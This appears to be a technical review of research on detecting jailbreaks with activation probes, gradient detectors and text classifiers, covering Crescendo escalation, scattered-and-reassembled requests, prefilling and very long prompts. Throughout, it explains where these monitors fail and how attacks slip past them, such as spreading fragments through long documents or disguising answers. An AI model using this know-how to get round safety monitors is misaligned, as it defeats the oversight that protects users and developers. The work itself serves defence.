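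To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe on the answer tokens of 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. It classified at least 99.7% of the held-out tokens correctly. That figure may overstate the probe's accuracy, because they describe splitting the data randomly by token, so tokens from one answer could be in both the training and the test data.

They then took five successful Crescendo attacks, which they had carried out by hand, and kept the words of each final harmful answer fixed. First they gave the model only the last exchange, then the last two, and so on up to the full conversation. The share of answer tokens that the probe flagged tended to fall as they included more history. In four of the five attacks, it dropped sharply as soon as they added the second-to-last exchange.

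They also replaced the history with a direct request for the harmful content, which considerably raised the share of flagged tokens in every case. When they instead prevented the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier answers, the share rose in some attacks and changed little in others. The probe scored the same words each time, so the differences came entirely from what preceded them.

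The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because their methods differed. Husieva and Alvarez probed activations at the end of the user's message, and their best direction came from multi-turn attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues probed activations from the model's answer, using a probe trained only on single exchanges.

They also measured success differently. AUROC depends only on whether attacks score above harmless conversations, whereas the share of flagged tokens depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose attacks score 3 and harmless conversations score −2 on single turns, with a threshold of 0. If a long history lowers every score by 4, attacks score −1 and harmless conversations −6. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe misses every attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not compare their attacks with harmless multi-turn conversations, so we can't tell from their results whether the scores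 of harmless conversations shift as well.

If the probe's scores shift on harmless conversations as well as on attacks, a new threshold would repair it, but if only the attacks shift, it needs new training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest that the probe may be reacting to some other difference between its training data and Crescendo conversations, and not to the model's representation of harm.

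The studies disagree about the effect of pasting the conversation into a single message, which lowered the AUROC in the first study and changed almost nothing in the second. The choice of tokens might explain this too, but five attacks on two versions of one model are too few to tell.

### Measuring the change between turns

If the conversation history shifts the activations, a detector could track that shift. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) tries this on assistants that hold private records. In its main scenario, the assistant talks to an insurance agent about a patient. The assistant is allowed to discuss the policy and the latest hospital visit but not the rest of the medical history. A request that is improper from an insurer could be routine from a doctor, so whether it is harmful depends on who is asking.

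Let aₜ be the activation at the last token of the conversation up to turn t. Das and Fioretto define the "activation velocity" as the change since the previous turn,

vₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁,

and train a linear probe on these changes. With w as the probe's weights, the score after t turns is the running total, or "cumulative drift":

Cₜ = v₁·w + v₂·w + … + vₜ·w.

The detector flags the conversation when Cₜ passes a threshold. This sounds like a record of the whole path, but the intermediate terms cancel:

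Cₜ = (a₁ − a₀)·w + (a₂ − a₁)·w + … + (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)·w = (aₜ − a₀)·w.

The drift depends only on the starting activation and the latest one. If a·w takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 4 in one conversation and 0, 5, −1 and 4 in another, both end with a drift of 4. Das and Fioretto acknowledge that the score does not retain the path. If the starting activation a₀ is the same for every conversation, the drift ranks the conversations in the same order as an ordinary linear probe with weights w applied to their latest activations.

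Using velocities can make a difference only in training, where the probe learns w from single steps. To see whether this helps, Das and Fioretto trained a second probe on the total displacement aₜ − a₀. The velocity probe raised one false alarm on the insurance conversations and caught every Crescendo attack, while the displacement probe made no errors on the insurance conversations but missed two Crescendo attacks. They call this comparison preliminary, and a difference of three cases is too small to show that velocities are better.

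On GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, the detector caught every simulated insurance attack within three turns of a 20-turn conversation. It flagged few harmless conversations, with a peak of 10% at the second turn for GPT-OSS-20B. Llama Guard 4, Meta's general-purpose safety classifier, missed 65% of the attacks and flagged every harmless conversation. It is a weak baseline because it did worse than guessing.

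This scenario used 80 conversations, half of them for training. The paper gives a false alarm rate of 0.05% for Qwen2.5-32B, which is hard to reconcile with so few cases, since one false alarm would already amount to several percent. The early detection could also just reflect differences in how the simulated attackers and simulated honest users wrote. Das and Fioretto matched the style of harmless prompts to that of the attacks in their single-prompt tests, but they describe no such matching for the conversations.

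A second test used more data, with 450 attacks and 450 harmless conversations. In each attack, the attacker split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and asked them all in one conversation, so the model could still relate them to each other. On six models, accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. Accuracy on equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations does not determine the false alarm rate.

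These attacks ranged from hate speech to unqualified medical advice, and Das and Fioretto suggest training a separate probe for each type of harm. Their other measurements support this. A general harm probe for GPT-OSS-20B classified at most 65% of the single-turn insurance prompts correctly at any layer. On Qwen2.5-32B, the privacy direction for the insurance scenario was almost perpendicular to the privacy direction for a scenario about scheduling meetings.

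### How much history a detector needs

A detector that always reads the whole conversation uses more memory and may include a lot of irrelevant text. The evidence on whether the extra history helps is mixed, and some of it comes from detectors that are not activation probes.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, present JDPI, a detector that benefits from conversation history. JDPI is a text classifier that uses a separate, much smaller language model to turn the user's text into a vector, without using the internals of the model it protects. Qiu and Li first trained the smaller model to place harmful texts near each other and away from harmless ones. They then grouped each kind into clusters and took the centre of each cluster as a "prototype". JDPI compares a new text's distance to the nearest harmful prototype with its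 distance to the nearest harmless one.

They tested it on conversations in which the attacker used a word-substitution code and spread the instructions over several turns. Nearly half of the harmless conversations were hard negatives, which used harmful vocabulary but had a harmless goal. A flag at any turn counted as blocking the whole conversation.

| Input to JDPI | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
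|---|---|---|---|
| Current user message | 77.23% | 6.34% | 51.22% |
| All user messages so far | 89.29% | 4.23% | 21.95% |

In a test set of 896 conversations, that means 96 fewer false alarms and 12 fewer missed attacks. Flagging every conversation would have scored 63.39%, because that was the share of attacks. A conventional classifier on the same vectors flagged every conversation, both with and without the history.

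Part of JDPI's gain may come from the threshold. Qiu and Li had set it on complete prompts, and the accumulated history comes to resemble a complete prompt in a way that a single message does not. A badly placed threshold causes more errors under the any-turn rule, because each turn is another chance for a false alarm. If each turn had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in five turns would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. History is also unusually important for these attacks, since a coded message makes little sense without the turn that explains the code.

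Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, got the opposite result using gradients instead of activations. They used GradSafe, which adds an agreeable opening such as "Sure" after the prompt and computes a gradient, which describes how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, so GradSafe scores a prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient for known harmful prompts.

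They applied this to 537 multi-turn attacks written by people and 2,000 real conversations from WildChat with a similar distribution of lengths. The detector scored the user's messages in windows of one or more consecutive turns and kept the highest score, or else scored all the user's messages together. They also tested 149 successful Crescendo attacks. The AUROCs were:

| Text scored at once | Human-written attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | Crescendo, Llama-3.1-8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
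|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three turns | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven turns | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All turns | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the detector did worse against human-written attacks when it used more of the conversation history. This held even for conversations of seven or more turns, where it scored 0.86 using single turns and 0.74 using the whole history. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since every harmless turn adds a gradient unrelated to the harm. On Qwen, using the whole history worked best, but no amount of history worked well.

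For successful Crescendo attacks, the values below 0.5 mean that the attacks looked safer than ordinary conversations. The attackers phrased their questions neutrally, and the harmful content appeared in the model's answers, which the detector did not process. An activation probe need not have this limitation, because the activation at the end of the latest message can reflect the model's earlier answers. Husieva and Alvarez included the model's answers in their full-context version, which may be one reason conversation history helped there. Dilution is also less of a problem for a probe that reads one late activation than for one that averages the scores of all tokens.

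The choice of harmless conversations affected the results more than the length of the window did. When Sheta and colleagues replaced WildChat with 183 polished conversations written by a language model, the AUROC for three-turn windows rose from 0.76 to 0.98. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. The studies by Husieva and Alvarez and by Das and Fioretto also relied on generated conversations, and their results could fall similarly on real traffic.

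*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) measures how much of the conversation history an attack needs. It takes successful attacks, removes the earliest user messages and sends the rest to the model in a new conversation, where the model writes fresh answers. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that still reaches the original level of success, within a small tolerance. In 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming on Llama-3.3-70B, the horizon averaged 51% of the messages, or between two and three. For two-turn attacks the average was 73%. The horizon of a two-turn attack can only be one or two messages, so the last message alone must have been enough in about 54% of those cases.

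A detector limited to the last three turns would therefore still receive a complete attack in many five-turn conversations. Those turns would also work as an attack if someone sent them alone, so the detector needs to be able to catch them without the earlier history anyway. But some attacks need every turn, even if the average attack doesn't, and a message the attack doesn't need may still help a detector recognise the user's goal. The horizon also depends on the automatic judge that scores the answers.

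Wei and colleagues retrained TurnGate, a text monitor that decides after each turn whether to block the conversation. Its training normally rewards an early decision partly for what happens in all later turns, but they rewarded each decision only for its own turn. The retrained monitor did worse at the original threshold, but almost as well as the original monitor once they chose a new threshold. The experiment shows that rewards from distant turns add little to training. It doesn't show how much of the conversation the monitor has to read, because the monitor read the same dialogue in every version.

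## Requests scattered through one prompt and reassembled by the model

In principle, a probe is well suited to detecting a reconstruction attack, because the prompt contains every fragment of the harmful request and the model has to combine them to comply.

The model may not combine the scattered fragments until it starts to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable at that point. The model tends to write out the reassembled fragments in a form that resembles a cipher, and their classifiers had already learned to block ciphers.

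This observation comes from red-teaming, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report how often it holds. It also does not establish what the classifier reacts to. If the classifier reacts to the cipher-like form, it might also flag a harmless question scattered and reassembled in the same way.

Prefilling, a different attack, offers cleaner evidence for having a probe read the model's answer. The attacker writes the first words of the answer, so the model continues as if it had already agreed. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that activations at the end of the prompt then resemble those for a harmless request, and that five defences that decide from the prompt all fail. A probe that read the answer had an AUROC between 0.968 and 1.000 on seven models, and stopping the answer when the probe fired cut the attack's success rate to zero on all seven. But a prefilling attack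 states its harmful request openly in the prompt, so this result doesn't show that a probe can recognise a request from scattered fragments.

### What the disguise costs the attacker

Scattering a question and disguising the answer lowers the model's accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by applying two attacks of this kind to GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4, which was allowed to reason before answering, scored 74.2% on the plain questions, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second.

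The questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second. An attacker who needs reliable expert help gets little from the first attack, even if no monitor detects it.

The second attack is more worrying, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that degrade the model's answers less. Both attacks scattered the question and disguised the answer, so the reported figures combine the two effects, and scattering alone may do less damage. If a monitor reads only prompts, the attacker can ask for a plain answer and avoid the damage from disguising it. Monitoring answers as well forces the attacker to do both, which helps somewhat even when the attack succeeds, because disguising the answer can degrade it further.

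### A linear probe that runs during the answer

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. The probe reads activations from all layers and scores every token as the model writes. The rest of the design deals with two problems: single tokens can produce extreme scores by accident, and the training labels apply to a whole exchange (a prompt with its answer) without marking where the harm begins.

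To address the first difficulty, training averages the probe's logits over 16 consecutive tokens. A logit is the sum w·x + b before the sigmoid. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 20, the average is about −0.6, and the text still looks harmless. If all sixteen have a logit of 2, the average is 2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88. Performance was best with a window of about 16 tokens and declined with much shorter or longer ones. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window. It mixes each new logit with the previous average, so the system needs to store only one number between tokens.

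The probe depends on the model to join the fragments, so that the activations in the answer reflect the whole request. Averaging over 16 tokens can't join fragments that are thousands of tokens apart.

The second difficulty arises when two texts, A and B, open with the same harmless passage. Text A then turns harmful and has the label 1, while text B stays harmless and has the label 0. An activation depends only on the text so far, so the probe must give the shared opening the same score p in both. With ordinary cross-entropy at every token, the opening contributes −ln p in text A and −ln(1 − p) in text B, and the sum is smallest at p = 0.5. Training would therefore push the probe to give a harmless passage a score of 0.5 because some texts that begin that way become harmful later.

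Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position t in a text the weight

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged logit and the sum runs over all positions in the text. The setting τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the weight favours high logits, and they set it to 1. The loss for the text is the weighted sum of the losses at its positions.

We can see the effect by treating each text as two positions, the opening and the rest. If the probe already handles the rest well, with a logit of 4 in text A and −4 in text B, only the logit for the opening is left to choose.

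| Logit for the shared opening | Score p | Total loss with equal weights | Total loss with the weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 1.57 | 0.06 |

With equal weights, the probe has a lower loss if it scores the opening as 50% likely to be harmful than if it scores it as harmless. The weighting reverses this by a wide margin, because the opening of text A then has a weight of less than 0.001 and its large loss adds little to the total.

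Giving every position in a harmful text a low score still produces a high loss, because the weights in each text add up to 1. If both positions in text A had a logit of −3, the loss for that text would be about 3. In a harmless text, one confident false alarm takes nearly all the weight. This suits the system, because a single flag stops the answer.

This matters especially for reconstruction attacks, where most of the prompt can be an ordinary document or program. A probe that learned to score every such document 0.5 would be useless at a low false alarm rate.

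Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe without averaging, without the weighting, and without either. Averaging and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. They also tried scoring each position by the highest score so far, which matches the rule that a single flag stops the answer. This method did worse, perhaps because only the highest-scoring position then affects the training.

### The test on red-team attacks

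The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed training data. Each detector's threshold was set to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat.

About 1.4% of the attacks, or roughly 100 of the 7,000, succeeded against the probe that used activations from all layers. The probe did better than a text classifier fine-tuned from a small internal model and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model about three times the size of the internal one. It also flagged more of the harmless scientific requests.

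The 1.4% figure is a strong result for a linear probe, but it covers several kinds of attack in the red-team data, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report a separate miss rate for reconstruction attacks. If those attacks made up a tenth of the data, the probe could have missed one in seven of them and still reached 1.4% overall.

Attack success differs from the probe's miss rate because an attack counted as successful only if an automatic grader judged the answer harmful and the probe never flagged it. An answer that the grader did not judge harmful counted as a successful defence even if the probe flagged nothing. A flag at any point also counted as a successful defence, even if the model had already written harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may underestimate attack success. They also limited exchanges to 20,000 tokens, but an attacker could scatter fragments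 through a much longer document.

The test is easier than it sounds because few WildChat users, whose conversations serve as the harmless examples, ask about weapons-related science, and fewer still scatter a question through a program. A probe could do well by reacting to the subject or to the odd form of the prompt, and the extra flags on harmless scientific requests suggest that the subject plays some part. The comparison doesn't include harmless questions scattered in the same way as the attacks, which would be the natural hard negatives.

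### Combining the probe with a text classifier

The best detector in the test was a combination of the probe and the Haiku classifier, which let through substantially fewer attacks than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the two logits:

z = α · z_probe + (1 − α) · z_classifier.

If the classifier gives an attack a logit of −1 and the probe gives it 3, their average is 1. Averaging can therefore catch an attack that the classifier alone would miss, if the probe's logit is high enough.

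Averaging helps only if the two detectors make different mistakes. Combining the two text classifiers brought a much smaller gain, and their scores ranked the attacks more similarly than those of the probe and the Haiku classifier did. The difference between the probe and the Haiku classifier is striking because the probe was trained on scores from another text classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4.

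For each pair of detectors, Cunningham and colleagues chose the α that gave the lowest attack success on the test data. This favors the combinations in the comparison, since the single detectors had no such setting to tune. The advantage is probably small for the pairing of the probe with the Haiku classifier, because equal weights did almost as well. The system they later ran on live traffic used a similar mix.

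The source of the attacks might also exaggerate the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier paid red-teamers to break systems guarded only by text classifiers. If the test exchanges came from such campaigns, they would include many attacks designed to get past text classifiers, and two text classifiers would tend to miss the same ones. A probe that nobody was trying to defeat would then look unusually good at catching what a text classifier misses. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same work, also claims that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output, but a test on stored attacks can't show whether that is true.

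### Requiring more than one suspicious stretch

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) start from the false alarms on scientific requests in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. The work is partly Anthropic's, and two of its authors, Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, also led the earlier paper. They argue that the weighted loss lets a few high-scoring tokens determine the outcome, so a dangerous-sounding term can trigger an alarm in a harmless text. In one of their examples, the earlier probe flagged a request from a novelist who wanted a name for an invented disease and suggested "Neo-Ebola".

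Their probe is still linear and still averages logits over windows of 16 tokens. During training, however, it scores the whole text by the mean of the K highest window averages, with K = 8, and the loss applies to that single score. K = 8 worked better than 4 or 16.

They add a penalty for uneven scores. Each window t has a weight aₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/2), which is larger for more suspicious windows. With μ as the weighted mean of the window logits, the penalty is

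Σ aₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ aₜ.

The penalty is about 8.6 for a text with window logits of −3, −3, −3 and 3, and zero for a text at −3 throughout. He and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.01 before adding it to the loss, and they apply it only to harmless texts. The evidence in a harmful text may be in several separate places, and applying the penalty to harmful texts made detection slightly worse.

The first change may not work for the reason they give, which is that several windows must support a decision. Each window covers 16 tokens and starts one token after the previous one, so a token with an extreme logit raises the average of all 16 windows that contain it. The eight highest windows can all be among those 16. If the token has a logit of 50 and its neighbours have −2, each of those windows averages 1.25, and so do the top eight together. Under these formulas, a single token can still determine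 the decision. The gain may come from some other effect of the new loss on training.

He and colleagues trained probes on reconstruction and disguised-answer attacks, using three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They report that at a false alarm rate of 1%, the new probe's hit rate was 35.55% higher, in relative terms, than that of strong earlier probes that also score text as it arrives. Since a hit rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier probes caught at most 74% of the harmful exchanges at that setting. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982, again barely reflecting a large difference at low false alarm rates.

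Most of the results use "log-space AUROC", which is in effect the average hit rate as the false alarm rate goes from 0.1% to 10%, with each tenfold increase weighted equally. Random guessing scores about 2%. On Llama, the average over two biology test sets rose from 65.35% to 82.15%. The new way of combining windows accounts for 13.5 points of that gain, and the penalty accounts for the other 3.3.

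The two test sets are very different. One combines the 7,000 red-team exchanges from the earlier paper with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. The other consists of conversations about biology, some harmful and some not. He and colleagues give averages for the earlier Anthropic probe and its separate results on the first set, from which its results on the second follow:

| Model | Red-team attacks and ordinary chat, earlier probe | The same, new probe | Biology conversations, earlier probe | The same, new probe |
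|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 94.1% | 35.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.2% | 95.2% | 46.9% | 74.0% |

The new probe improves most on the biology conversations, where the harmless cases share their vocabulary with the harmful ones. It had less room to improve on the red-team attacks, which are the closer test of reconstruction, and a probe that just averages all the token logits slightly beat it there on Qwen3 and Gemma. The red-team set is also easy as measured by ordinary AUROC, since an older kind of probe reached about 0.998 with Llama. The new probe's main achievement is therefore telling misuse from expert discussion more reliably. The results are weaker evidence of whether probes can recognise a request from its fragments, because they aren't reported separately for reconstruction attacks in either test set.

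He and colleagues also compared the probe with text classifiers they fine-tuned from the same open models. On Llama, the two nearly tied in biology, with 82.15% for the probe and 82.40% for the classifier. The probe scored about ten points higher than the classifier in chemistry, but 7.5 points lower on the "high-stakes" conversations that McKenzie and colleagues collected. He and colleagues suggest that shorter texts and looser definitions hurt the probe on those conversations, which average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons-related ones. The biology result is consistent with the near tie between Anthropic's probe and its Haiku classifier, although an 8-billion-parameter open model trained with one pass through the data is a weaker baseline.

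The choice of which activations to probe within a layer also made a surprising difference. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. The layer adds both results to a running total, and most probes read that total. He and colleagues did better by reading the output of one part directly. In chemistry, the feedforward outputs beat the running total by 7 to 12 points. In biology, the attention outputs were best on Llama and Gemma, by about two points, but the feedforward outputs were best on Qwen3, so the results don't establish that attention is what combines the fragments.

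The probes still have trouble with expert vocabulary. To isolate this problem, He and colleagues took 64 terms associated with biological weapons and had a language model put each into harmless prompts such as crossword clues, typo corrections and questions about word origins. They kept the 448 prompts that a second model rated as clearly innocent. All the probes did worse on these prompts than on the other biology tests. The new probe still did better than the earlier Anthropic probe, by 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3.

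The fine-tuned classifier declined by a similar amount, so the weakness isn't specific to probes. Most probes also flagged players who wanted advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. He and colleagues add that long professional discussions can produce sustained high scores like those from malicious planning. The new rule doesn't help with these discussions, because many of their windows are suspicious by its standard.

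### Completing a warning instead of reading activations

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present SafeProbing, another method for monitoring an answer while the model writes it. They noticed that models sometimes add a disclaimer after giving harmful instructions, which suggests that the model has detected the harm despite complying. SafeProbing checks for signs of that detection at intervals before the answer is complete.

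The system pauses at a random 20% of the tokens and appends "Note that this is" to the unfinished answer. It then measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical", using the average loss per token, where a token's loss is −ln of the probability the model gives it. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.14 per token. If the average loss is below 2 at any check, the system discards the answer and sends a refusal. Otherwise it removes the added words and the model continues its answer.

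SafeProbing uses the model's predictions for the next words and has no classifier trained on activations, so it isn't an activation probe despite its name. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the model does the checking, while the original writes the answer.

With this method, a check made only at the end of an answer can miss harmful details earlier in it. In one published example, the loss was 4.37 after a general introduction, fell to 0.07 among the harmful details and rose to 5.29 after a closing remark about how people can protect themselves.

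This also held for a published reconstruction attack called DRA ("disguise and reconstruction"), which Zhao and colleagues report separately from other attacks. They count a defence as successful if the text classifier Llama Guard 3 judges the final output safe. On Qwen2.5-7B, checking only the finished answer gave a success rate of 61.5%. Checking at 5% of the tokens raised it to 93.3%, and checking at 20% raised it to 95.6%. On Mistral-7B, the corresponding rates were 91.0%, 98.1% and 98.3%. Without a defence, Qwen2.5-7B produced safe output for 5.6% of the attack prompts and Mistral-7B for 15.6%.

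More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. With checks at 20% of the tokens, SafeProbing wrongly refused 18 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts on Qwen2.5 and 11 on Mistral, fewer than the detectors it was compared with. Answers took about 1.5 times as long, or 1.12 times with checks at 5% of the tokens.

Results on three further models were much weaker, but only for the reconstruction attack. Zhao and colleagues ran DRA and three other attacks on all five models, using a different set of harmful requests:

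| Model | DRA, no defence | DRA, SafeProbing | Worst result on the other three attacks, SafeProbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 93% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 69% | 94% |
| GLM-4-9B | 18% | 61% | 92% |

On the last three models, between a quarter and two fifths of the reconstruction attacks got through, against at most 8% for any other attack. The fine-tuning helped, but it doesn't explain the gap, because on every model DRA was also the hardest attack for the version without fine-tuning. The disguise may keep these models from recognising the content as illegal even while they write it. A linear probe might still find a usable signal in the activations, or it might fail on the same answers. In their work on ciphers, He et al. found that probes gain little from text the model can't decode.

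The table also shows that an average across attacks can hide a weakness against one of them. If a test set contained equal numbers of the four attacks, SafeProbing would stop about 88% of them on GLM-4-9B while letting 39% of the reconstruction attacks through. The 1.4% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their probe is the same kind of average.

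## Linear and nonlinear probes compared on escalating and very long conversations

Kramár and colleagues reported each probe's errors separately for each kind of attack, which reveals weaknesses that an average could hide. They compared thirteen probe variants and three Gemini models prompted to classify the text, all on the same cyber-misuse data. The probes all run on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differ mainly in how they combine as many as a million activations into a single score.

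### The probe designs

Suppose a text has n tokens with activations x₁, …, xₙ. The mean-pooled linear probe scores every token with the same weights and takes the average:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ.

As before, adding a bias and applying the sigmoid turns f into a score between 0 and 1.

The moving-average probe keeps the weights w and changes only the aggregation:

m₀ = 0, mⱼ = ½ (w·xⱼ) + ½ mⱼ₋₁, f = maxⱼ mⱼ.

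The moving average gives the latest token a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. The result is high if any short phrase in the text scores highly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this rule in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* because a mean does badly on long inputs. On prompts about biological weapons, their probe did worse than the smallest text classifier they trained when it used a mean, but better than the second smallest when it used the moving average.

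Their version applies the sigmoid to each token before averaging, so one token can add at most 0.5 to the result. Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores, which have no upper limit, so a single extreme token can set off the probe.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network. The MLP probe runs it on each activation and averages the outputs:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ MLP(xⱼ), with MLP(x) = A₁ · ReLU(A₂ · x).

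A₁ and A₂ are matrices of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the ReLU, the two matrices would multiply into one and the probe would be linear. The main results don't include this probe, but the remaining designs all start with an MLP, which outputs a vector yⱼ for each token instead of a single number.

The attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has two learned vectors, v and q. The product v·yⱼ scores how harmful a token looks, and exp(q·yⱼ) is the weight that the token gets in the average. Each pair of vectors is called a head, and the probe adds up the results of its heads:

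f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ].

Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can update each head's average as a new token arrives, without a fresh pass over the whole text. If A is a head's average so far, s is the new token's harm score and β is the new token's share of the total weight, the updated average is A + β(s − A). The probe has to store only two numbers per head, however long the text is.

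MultiMax drops the weights and takes the highest-scoring token for each head:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

The maximum of rolling attention means is a compromise between attention and MultiMax. It computes the attention average within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head, with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ), that is

f = maxₜ [ Σ aⱼ (v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ ], with both sums over j = t−9, …, t.

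Each window's average depends only on the ten tokens in it, so harmless text added after a suspicious passage can't lower the score. McKenzie and colleagues had introduced a version without attention weights, which takes the maximum of rolling means over 40-token windows. Kramár and colleagues chose the attention version for their further experiments and call it the "selected probe".

They also used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at using maxima without being told to. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the text.

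### Ten suspicious tokens among 900,000

Suppose harmless tokens score −2, ten consecutive suspicious tokens score 6, and the probe flags any text with a total above 0. Suppose the attention probe has also learned to give a suspicious token 400 times the weight of an ordinary one. These numbers are invented, but the second text is about as long as the long prompts in the Gemini study.

| Aggregation | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
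|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.92 | −2.00 |
| Attention | 4.41 | −1.96 |
| Moving average with maximum | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Maximum of ten-token means | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The mean misses the passage in both texts. In the longer text, the ten tokens raise the mean by less than 0.0001 points.

Attention works on the shorter text, where a suspicious token would need only about 33 times the weight of an ordinary one. On the longer text, it would need about 30,000 times the weight, and training on short texts does not require a probe to learn such an extreme ratio.

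Taking the maximum score avoids dilution, but a longer text has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each token of a harmless text had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens would set off an alarm 0.1% of the time, and a text of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Scores of neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real increase would be smaller, but a threshold that suits short texts can still be much too low for long ones.

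### The data and the threshold rule

The training set contained 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. Training also included hard negatives, but the paper doesn't give their number. Training included no long prompts, because the activations for a million tokens are too large for the usual training setup. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data.

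They also set the thresholds on the validation data, which contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The test is harder because its ordinary prompts were all about coding, a subject absent from the ordinary validation prompts, and because it applied thresholds chosen on short texts to long and multi-turn ones.

The paper's rule weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so lowering the threshold to catch one more attack in a hundred is worthwhile only if it adds less than one false alarm per thousand ordinary prompts.

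The same weights produce the overall error on the test data. The published totals match

(50·O + 2·H + 5·M) / 57,

where O is the average false alarm rate over two sets of ordinary prompts, short and long, H is the average over two sets of hard negatives, and M is the average miss rate over five sets of attacks. Two of those five sets use jailbreaks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, O is about 0.5%, H is 16.9% and M is 11.5%, which gives 2.04%.

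The overall error is a poor guide to how well a probe detects escalating conversations. These conversations make up only one of the five attack sets, so their miss rate has a weight of 1/57. Missing all of them instead of none would raise the overall error by only 1.75 percentage points, the same increase as from a four-point rise in the false alarm rate on long ordinary prompts.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows how badly a probe's threshold can transfer from one kind of text to another. A threshold meant to block 1% of a general collection of instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark. The probe also distinguished two harmless collections from each other with an AUROC of 0.79, so it was evidently responding to something about the source of the text as well as to harm.

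### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues made the long test prompts by adding code from public repositories to short requests. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came before the code, after it or just before the last repository. The team removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because their requests matched ones in the training data.

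| Detector | Misses on long attacks | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average with maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention, trained on short texts | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long texts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Selected rolling probe | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% |

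The results follow the pattern in the invented example. The mean probe and the attention probe trained on short texts both miss nearly all attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many alarms on long texts, but in their results the attention probe raised no false alarms and missed 88% of attacks.

The attention probe could handle long prompts once it was trained on them, but this made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling probe does almost as well with no long prompts in its training data, which is the strongest argument for it.

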